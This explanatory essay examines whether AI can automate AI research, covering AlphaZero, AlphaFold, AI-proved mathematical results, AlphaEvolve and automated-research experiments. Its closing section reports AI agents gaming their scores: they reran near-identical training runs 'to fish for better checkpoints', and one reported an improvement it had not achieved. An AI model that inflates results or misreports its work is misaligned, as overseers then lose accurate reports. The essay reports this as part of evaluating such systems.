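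The same article reports that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a security benchmark. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%, so the failure rate roughly halved. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call the new model's skill at attacks a "step-change" over earlier models. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, but the UK's AI Security Institute also found a step up in its own tests. It added that AI had already been improving rapidly in this field. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete tasks meant for beginners.

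This is a good example of an ability growing strong without being the target of training. It isn't clearly emergent by the 2022 definition, though, because the previous model already had a good deal of it and further growth was predictable from the trend. The model also improved outside security. In its report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, which fits its explanation that a general improvement raised this skill along with the rest.

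This example calls for caution because Anthropic is the only source for what went into the training, and outsiders can't check its account. Software security is also very close to programming, which Anthropic did train the model to do. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended, as good programmers do whenever they fix a bug. Training text also includes a great deal of public writing about security. The example is therefore fairly strong evidence that skills carry over to neighbouring fields, but little evidence about distant ones.

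### What the hypothesis needs

The important question for AI research is how far abilities carry over from one field to another. AI companies already train models to write code and run experiments, so excellence at those would not be an unplanned ability. Research taste would be a better test of link one. If it appeared in a model that had practised only on tasks a program can score, that would be a much bigger jump than the one from programming to security. The hypothesis as stated depends on unplanned abilities of that kind.

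An AI could improve its successors whether it took a month or five years to become a superhuman researcher. Suddenness mainly affects how much warning people would get, and they might not get much if they only check whether AIs can finish whole projects. Suppose a research project requires 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. With a 99% chance of getting each step right, an AI would complete about 0.7% of its projects. At 99.9%, it would complete about 61%. Someone testing whole projects would see almost no successes and then frequent ones, while someone testing individual steps would see the error rate fall tenfold.

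In real projects, an AI can notice a mistake and go back, so it can succeed at a higher error rate, and the jump could come sooner than the formula predicts. Evaluators are more likely to anticipate the jump if they test the parts of a project separately, run enough attempts to catch rare successes, and give current models some extra training on the task. The seed experiments suggest that they should also test every new model, even one of the same size and design as the last. If an ability is close to its threshold, the previous model may have lacked it only by chance.

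## In which fields is AI superhuman, and why those?

An ability can appear without warning and still fall short of what the best people can do. The hypothesis's second link requires AI to beat the best human experts in at least one field, and AI has done this in two ways. DeepMind built systems that each do a single task, such as playing board games or predicting the shapes of proteins. More recently, AI companies have trained general-purpose models on problems whose answers a program can check, and those models now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

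### AlphaZero and AlphaFold

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. It consists of a neural network and a search program. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Both are worthless at first. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the search looks ahead about 800 times, using the network to decide which continuations to explore.
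2. AlphaZero plays a move that the search explored often. It does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
3. The training program adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

At each position it reaches, the search picks the move with the highest value of

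*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average estimate for the positions the move has led to so far, and *P* is the network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried the move, and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1, *P* is 0.1 and *N* is 100, the second term is 1 for an untried move and 0.1 after nine tries. The search therefore starts with moves that look promising and shifts towards moves that have turned out well.

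AlphaZero chooses better moves when it searches ahead than when it relies on its neural network alone. The network is trained to imitate the search's choices, which improves the next search. AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules determine who won. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips, and overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after about four hours. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost six.

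Developers of general-purpose AI reused AlphaZero's basic method of making many attempts, checking the results and adjusting the network towards whatever worked. AlphaZero's skill didn't transfer, since a network trained only on chess can't do anything else. The method is also harder to apply outside board games. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, but the next line of a proof could be almost anything, so it is much harder to look ahead systematically. Self-play also supplies an opponent of exactly the right strength, whereas an open problem has a fixed difficulty that may be far beyond a weak learner.

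AlphaFold predicts the shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into, which can take months to measure in a laboratory. Its second version learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured. It also compared each protein with its relatives in other species, because parts of the chain that tend to mutate together are probably touching. In 2020 it easily won a contest to predict shapes that the organisers had not yet published.

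AlphaFold had no self-play and no quick way to check a new prediction, but it could learn from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. A large enough stock of known answers can evidently make up for slow checking, though few fields have one as good. AlphaFold also borrowed attention from language models, so in this case a method spread from general AI to a specialised system.

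### How training on checkable answers works

In one common method of reinforcement learning, a language model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above average and less likely to produce the rest.

Suppose the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. More generally, if the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the variance of the scores is

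*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is one half and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

The program doesn't need a definition of good reasoning. If attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often, training makes checking more common. But a model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning, so checking a proof requires more than checking the final answer.

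Mathematicians can check every step of a proof with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier results. Mathematicians can add checked results to a shared library called Mathlib. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean becomes easier to use as more people contribute to Mathlib, and that Lean's checking lets researchers trust proofs written by an AI.

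Until recently, the obstacle to translating proofs into a formal language was the labour. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that the translation took five to ten times as long as writing the proof. They also explained that AI makes the translation more valuable. Experienced mathematicians can often tell that a colleague's proof is wrong before they find the mistake, because it has a bad "smell", but AI-written mathematics can assert that all odd numbers are prime and still look flawless.

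### From school competitions to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives talented school students six problems to solve in nine hours over two days. In 2024 DeepMind entered AlphaProof, which combined AlphaZero's kind of training with Lean, which checked its proofs, alongside a separate system for geometry. Together the two systems finished one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and one solution took three days.

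A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the time limit. The competition's graders marked its work, while former medallists graded an OpenAI model that got the same score. The general approach had overtaken the specialised one, although five students still beat both models with perfect scores. In July 2026, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* that he got perfect scores from GPT-5.6 at the push of a button.

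FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly models moved beyond school mathematics. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and a program compares the models' answers with theirs. The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. But somebody already knew the answer to each question, so even a perfect score would not prove that a model could do what no mathematician can, and open problems are a better test of that.

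In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about points on a plane. Two months earlier, Klowden and Tao had written that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. People supplied the question, which many mathematicians had worked on, but Kontorovich says that the model found the counterexample autonomously. Kucharski quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". About a week later, mathematicians used the proof's ideas to settle the sum-product problem, which is good evidence that the proof contained something worth learning.

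Shortly before, an amateur with a GPT-5.4 Pro subscription had solved an easier Erdős problem. Terence Tao said that everyone who had looked at it before had made a slight wrong turn at the first step. It is hard to know how many open problems are like that, but Kontorovich thinks quite a few are easier than their reputation suggests. An AI can also make many more failed attempts than a human mathematician could. In Kontorovich's example, an AI that tries 1,000 problems and solves 1% of them has written ten good papers, which would be a fantastic year for a mathematician.

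### Navier–Stokes

The open question about the Navier–Stokes equations was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's agents proved that the flow of a fluid initially at rest can break down in this way, even if the force pushing the fluid stays smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite. The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up.

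People contributed substantially to this result, even though it involved 10,000 agents. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove each version of the Navier–Stokes question. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, on fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used another AI tool to combine the groups' best ideas, and passed these on. The successful group had received such guidance.

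Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the agents also relied heavily on an earlier strategy by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did too. They had spent nearly a year working on closely related problems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

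But staff did not tell the agents how to complete the proof and did not expect one. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any". According to the same article, the computing cost millions of dollars. GPT-6 Astra then translated the proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. Six months earlier, Klowden and Tao had called this kind of translation too tedious to do routinely.

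### Theoretical computer science

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Lance Fortnow, a theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, said in its post *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but the published results leave out a much larger number of failures.

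One manuscript concerned matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of training a neural network. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. Google DeepMind had reduced the exponent to just under 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October, with a Lean proof. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 would mean about 5.6 million steps instead of a billion for *n* = 1,000. But the constant factors matter, and theoretically fast methods of this kind are often useless on matrices of practical size.

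Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch expected either a further improvement for matrix multiplication or a long wait for one. Instead, as he describes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is optimal. It had never occurred to him that anyone would prove this. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different.

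The refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, released on 26 October, shows especially clearly what a checked proof can and can't establish. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which you look for true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

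Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps whose exponent grows roughly as

*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

As *n* grows, this becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, so no fixed *c* can work. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it is 0.75 when *n* is 2⁶⁴ and 0.31 when *n* is 2¹⁰²⁴, which is far more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it offers no speedup on any puzzle that a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already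 use.

Anthropic had found its own refutation ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and that its researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Both companies checked their results in Lean. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof.

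Claude produced 14 million tokens to find the algorithm, while OpenAI's agents had used about 9,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes. The comparison is rough because the problems differ and nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed beforehand. Still, it counts against the idea that AI can solve famous problems only by brute force, or what Krakauer and colleagues might call "more with more".

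### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. By his own account, he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. OpenAI's agents had tried the same problem in September without success.

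The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for mathematicians to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. These checks were necessary because Lean's kernel would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

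Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks found no errors. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed too. Explaining the proof to people has been slower. Two days after the release, the guide Rubinstein is writing with the help of three AI systems had 265 pages, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Claude could test each attempt to shorten the code by running Lean again, but no program can tell whether a mathematician will understand an explanation. The guide was only days old, so this is weak evidence that AI is worse at explaining.

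### Is proof the whole of mathematics?

Toby Ord thinks that automating proof would leave the deepest work to people. His *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, from August 2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, describes proof as one stage in a long process of automation. Eminent mathematicians once spent around half their working lives on numerical calculation. Machines took that over, and software later took over much of the work of rearranging equations. Ord ranks asking good questions and founding new fields above proof.

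He argues that nobody could find good questions by going through all the possible ones. If a line of a journal holds 80 characters drawn from 50 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁶ possible lines, compared with about 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could settle each statement in a microsecond would never reach the unit-distance problem. Mathematicians must have some way of finding important questions without considering most of the unimportant ones.

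Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the yes-or-no question of whether it is true contains 199 of them and the answer supplies only one. This is a neat observation but a poor measure of difficulty, since the one missing bit for the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years to find.

Ord values new fields even more, because they let people ask questions that nobody could express before. His examples include probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces. He thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of modern geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. By contrast, he expects the returns from proving more theorems within an existing field to diminish fairly quickly.

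He points out that we have no good benchmark for asking questions, and so no good reward for training a model to ask them. He doesn't rule out that AI has this skill, but if it does, it must have picked it up as a by-product of training on mathematical texts or learning to prove things.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. Results since then have strengthened this point, but it doesn't show that AI is superhuman at mathematics as a whole. People posed every famous question that AI has answered, and in several cases had spent decades working out why it mattered.

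Ord overlooks some evidence in the proofs themselves that AI can ask good questions, at least in a limited form. A long proof depends on intermediate results, and there are as many possible intermediate results as there are possible theorems. An AI that found a route to the Riemann hypothesis must have been able to find useful ones. It probably learned to do this by training on proofs, where an intermediate result can be judged by whether it helps to complete the proof. It is harder to measure whether a question will still interest mathematicians in fifty years.

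The public record may also make AI's abilities look more skewed towards problem-solving than they are. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* points out that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. It is also an easy way to convince sceptics, so companies have good reason to concentrate on it. The essay predicts, perhaps correctly, that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

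Some mathematicians would draw the line between people and AI elsewhere. At the *Quanta* discussion, Akshay Venkatesh compared mathematics to storytelling and questioned whether proof is its central activity. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which matters mainly because the attempts to prove it led to so much other mathematics.

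In mathematics, AI is now superhuman at proving or disproving many precisely stated conjectures, but it has not shown that it is superhuman at deciding which conjectures are worth stating. That gap may not last. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of one of his proofs, but less than five years later it was finding the proofs itself.

### What these fields have in common

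AI became superhuman at board games and formal mathematics under three shared conditions: a check is fast and reliable, an attempt is cheap, and there are plenty of problems to practise on. The first two affect the cost of every success. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *k*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is

(*a* + *k*) / *p*.

In a hypothetical case, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs $1. Each success then costs $1,010 on average if checking an attempt costs one cent, but $101,000 if an expert paid $100 an hour has to spend an hour on each check.

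A check also has to be reliable, and more so as correct answers get rarer. Suppose again that one attempt in 1,000 is correct, but that the check wrongly passes 1% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it would pass 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones. A model trained on those results would receive about ten times as much reward for wrong answers as for correct ones. Lean almost never passes an incorrect proof, which is a large part of why thousands of agents can work on a proof. People can't check proofs at that scale. Vakil says he gets so many supposed proofs by email that he isn't going to check them.

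| Field or task | Checking a result | Cost of an attempt | Problems to practise on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board games | The rules decide | Very low | Unlimited, through self-play |
| Formal proof | Lean checks every step | Low for easy problems, millions of dollars for Navier–Stokes | Plentiful |
| Programming | Tests catch many errors but not all | Usually low | Plentiful |
| Protein structure | Slow laboratory work | Low for a prediction | Decades of measured structures |
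| Choosing research questions | May take years, and experts disagree | Low to suggest, high to pursue | Few with agreed answers |
| Legal judgement | Often no agreed answer | Low for an opinion | Many past cases, but disputed reasoning |

These conditions are not sufficient. Lean could check a solution to P versus NP as easily as any other proof, but nobody has one, and Fortnow still believes that solving it requires techniques AI won't come up with on its own. OpenAI's system also failed on more than 90% of the problems in its October release, even though its developers could check its answers. AI seems to do best on problems that can be solved by combining existing ideas in the right way and persisting for long enough, but nobody can tell in advance which open problems those are.

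AI's results are much less impressive in work without good checks. In the autumn that OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes, internal data Naam cites suggested that the company's AI could reliably complete only short pieces of everyday research. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were also much worse at choosing hypotheses than at engineering. These results are about AI research, so they can't show how AI would do in law or management, but they suggest that a model can be superhuman at proofs and still have poor judgement about what to try.

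A field can also become easier to check. In March 2026, mathematics had a reliable checker, but translating proofs for it was too laborious in most cases. By September, AI could do the translation overnight, so the same abilities that produced proofs had also made it practical to verify them. Programmers can similarly write more tests with AI's help. Checking is much harder to speed up when it depends on waiting for real-world results. No amount of intelligence will let a company find out today whether a new drug causes harm after ten years, or whether a law will work as intended. An AI might predict the answer well, but training it to do so would require many past cases in which somebody had waited to find out.

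## Is AI research work at which these systems excel?

People have been automating the checkable parts of AI research for about a decade. The indirect version of link three needs little more than this automation, but the direct version also needs research taste.

### Searching for network designs

*Neural architecture search* uses a program to look for better network designs. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published an influential version in 2016. One network, called the controller, designed another by choosing details such as the size of each layer's filters and which layers to connect. A program trained the new network, measured its accuracy on images it had not seen, and used that accuracy as the controller's reward. The search tested 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors. The best was about as accurate as the best networks people had designed for the same set of small images.

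In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tried choosing designs at random. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, they found that random choice did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard benchmarks, provided they gave up early on networks that were training badly. This makes sense if most of the skill lay in deciding what to search. Suppose one design in 20 is good enough. The chance that 60 random picks include at least one such design is

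1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The people who listed the possible designs had already excluded most of the bad ones, along with everything they hadn't thought of. Zoph and Le's search could only combine standard parts, so it would never have found the transformer, which other researchers at Google published the following year.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can search far more widely because a language model can propose almost any change to a program. People supply a program that works, mark the parts that may change, and write a second program to score the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

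1. It picks some high-scoring and varied programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a slower one supplies better ones.
3. The scoring program runs the changed code, starting with cheap tests so that bad ideas fail early.
4. Programs that do well join the database and can appear in later prompts.

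The parameters of the Gemini models stay the same throughout. The programs in the database improve, so each round starts from better material.

Google used several of AlphaEvolve's results. One, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Another made a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google's engineers had already tuned that routine by hand, so AlphaEvolve improved on expert work. The change also sped up training for the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

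But a routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortened the whole training run by only 1%, the routine took up about 5% of the run, so even eliminating it would have saved only about 5%. A company would need many such improvements, in many parts of the process, to double its pace.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several later systems that work in a similar way. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small transformer and tests each change against a fixed score. The company Prime Intellect used automated search to speed up training of another small language model and reported beating its human baseline. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code and are kept according to their scores on two programming benchmarks.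 AIDE² tests changes to the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² come closest to self-improvement, because the program they improve is itself an AI agent. Both still depend on benchmarks that people chose, and part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process never changes.

None of the famous mathematical results of 2026 is known to have improved an AI system. The faster method for multiplying matrices looks the most relevant, but it may well be useless for matrices of practical size. Programming has helped more directly. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, its report on capabilities and safety, does not mention this.

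### When people set the goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it runs the same test, asking the model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

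Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup in real training. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the original code is, and engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains the largest models. The human figure is also for one person's working day, so we can't infer from it what a team of specialists could do in a month. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. It shows very large gains in less than a year on a task similar to AlphaEvolve's.

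Anthropic's second test gave agents more freedom. It concerned whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

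(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, shared their findings and decided what to test next. However, they had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is a serious limitation because an AI company wants methods that work on its largest models.

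*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, partly answers it. Teams of five Claude agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with users who are wrong, in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the score before trying again. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Larger groups of agents also worked directly on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

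For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, usually within a working day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the human baseline looks rather weak.

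Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 from the agents' own choice of direction. Both sets did about equally well. The agents may be as good as an experienced researcher at choosing where to start, or the starting point may hardly matter when an attempt takes half an hour, because an agent can soon abandon a bad one. Research taste matters much more when each attempt uses thousands of chips for weeks.

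### Who chooses the score?

In all these tests, AI improved a score that people had chosen. Cindy Wu, responding on X to Patel's essay, argued that he had skipped the difficult part, which is to first define a metric that the system can't raise by cheating. Patel quotes her objection in full, including her claim that turning fuzzy concepts into such metrics is "most of the game of making AGI".

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much work this takes. They chose three to five benchmarks for each behaviour and kept another hidden from the agents. A second AI read the agents' code to check for cheating, and a separate test rejected any method that damaged general ability. They also combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. The ordinary average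 is 60%, but the geometric mean is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0)^(1/3) = 0,

so an agent gains nothing by ignoring one benchmark. These precautions mattered, because when agents worked on only one benchmark, the resulting methods did not generalise. The experiment supports Wu about who did the hard part, although people only had to do it once before the agents could try hundreds of methods.

Patel replies that good measures of general progress already exist: loss on unseen text, speed at learning new video games, number of open mathematical problems solved, and ability to work out general relativity from texts written before 1700.

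Loss is the most useful of these for everyday research because it is easy to measure and changes smoothly. But it is hard to use for comparing models trained on different data. A model trained on news will predict news better than one trained on science, even if the second is more capable. For this reason, Patel's own study of training data had to use benchmarks instead. The experiments with random seeds also showed that two models with nearly the same loss can have different abilities.

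The number of open problems solved is hard to fake, but it is a poor measure of generality if GPT-6 is still as narrow as Patel thinks. Passing the relativity test would be very impressive, but the test would give researchers little guidance until a model came close.

How quickly a system learns new games is closer to what people mean by general intelligence. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which models struggled to learn from experience. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models were winning over 90% of their runs of the video game Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty, after struggling with the game six months earlier. That is rapid progress, but players have been publishing advice about Slay the Spire for years, so winning it is different from mastering a game nobody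 has described. A fair test requires people to keep making new games.

Patel is therefore right that useful measures exist, but they don't remove the problem Wu describes. A company can use several imperfect measures and replace each one as models learn to exploit it. AI has progressed roughly this way so far, with people deciding when a measure has stopped being informative.

### Better data or better networks?

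Wu also objected that Patel assumed AI would simply automate the production of data. How serious this objection is depends on how much of AI's progress comes from data and who can improve that data.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes Patel's study with Jerry Han. They trained small models using combinations of seven public training recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network's design and training method. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, then calculated how much less computation a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score.

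| Change between 2019 and 2025 | Gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | About 15 times | 1.57 times |

Better data contributed more than three times as much as better recipes. Multiplying the two gains would give a factor of 44, but the combined gain was only about a third of that, which suggests that the two overlap when measured in computation.

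The largest models in the study used 10¹⁹ operations, while the largest training runs today use more than ten million times as many. Patel and Han give two reasons why the balance may differ at that scale. First, small models have little room for bad text, so they benefit greatly from careful filtering, whereas large models can take in almost everything. Second, the main value of newer recipes may have been to make huge training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a study of small models would miss most of that benefit.

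Beren Millidge, Zyphra's chief technology officer, reached a similar conclusion about data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), arguing that few changes to algorithms had made a massive difference in recent years. His main exception was reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and he thought even that depended heavily on data. He also saw signs that new algorithms were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the remaining gain may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs grow.

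This mostly supports Patel's argument. Someone who wants a better filter for web pages can train small models on differently filtered text and keep whichever filter works best. As the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han, automated researchers could do the same. But filtering can improve the data only up to a point, since most of the datasets came from the same collection of web pages. Patel has also credited AI-generated text, but the study did not test whether it helps.

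Producing data for reinforcement learning is harder to automate. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how companies do this for work such as debt-financed takeovers. An expert in such deals designs a simulated workplace with documents and spreadsheets, and writes the criteria for success. AI agents can speed this up, for example by interviewing the expert, but they still need the expert's knowledge of what a good deal looks like. Wu's objection is much stronger here than for filtering web pages.

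### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues ran the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio described, in which agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate computing budget. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

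The agents did not fail for lack of ideas, since the directions they proposed closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets, put together by hand or generated, and treated the disappointing results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budgets. Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the papers, and they identified many of the same problems that human reviewers later did. The agents mostly responded to the AI reviews by adding caveats.

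Some of these faults look fairly easy to correct. A program can check whether an agent has used its budget, so training could reward it for doing so. It is much harder to teach an agent to tell whether a negative result means the idea is bad or the test was too small. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost all the same faults.

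*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that falls between an open-ended project and a fixed benchmark, because the score was clear but the agents had to come up with the idea themselves. Each agent had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new training technique for language models. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it.

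Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous assessment, and 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for its method slowing down training. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5 made no improvement, though it reported one. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

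This kind of fishing can raise scores considerably. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will make a worthless method look about 1.5 points better than it is. The agents knew the repetition would inflate their scores, which is the problem Wu had in mind.

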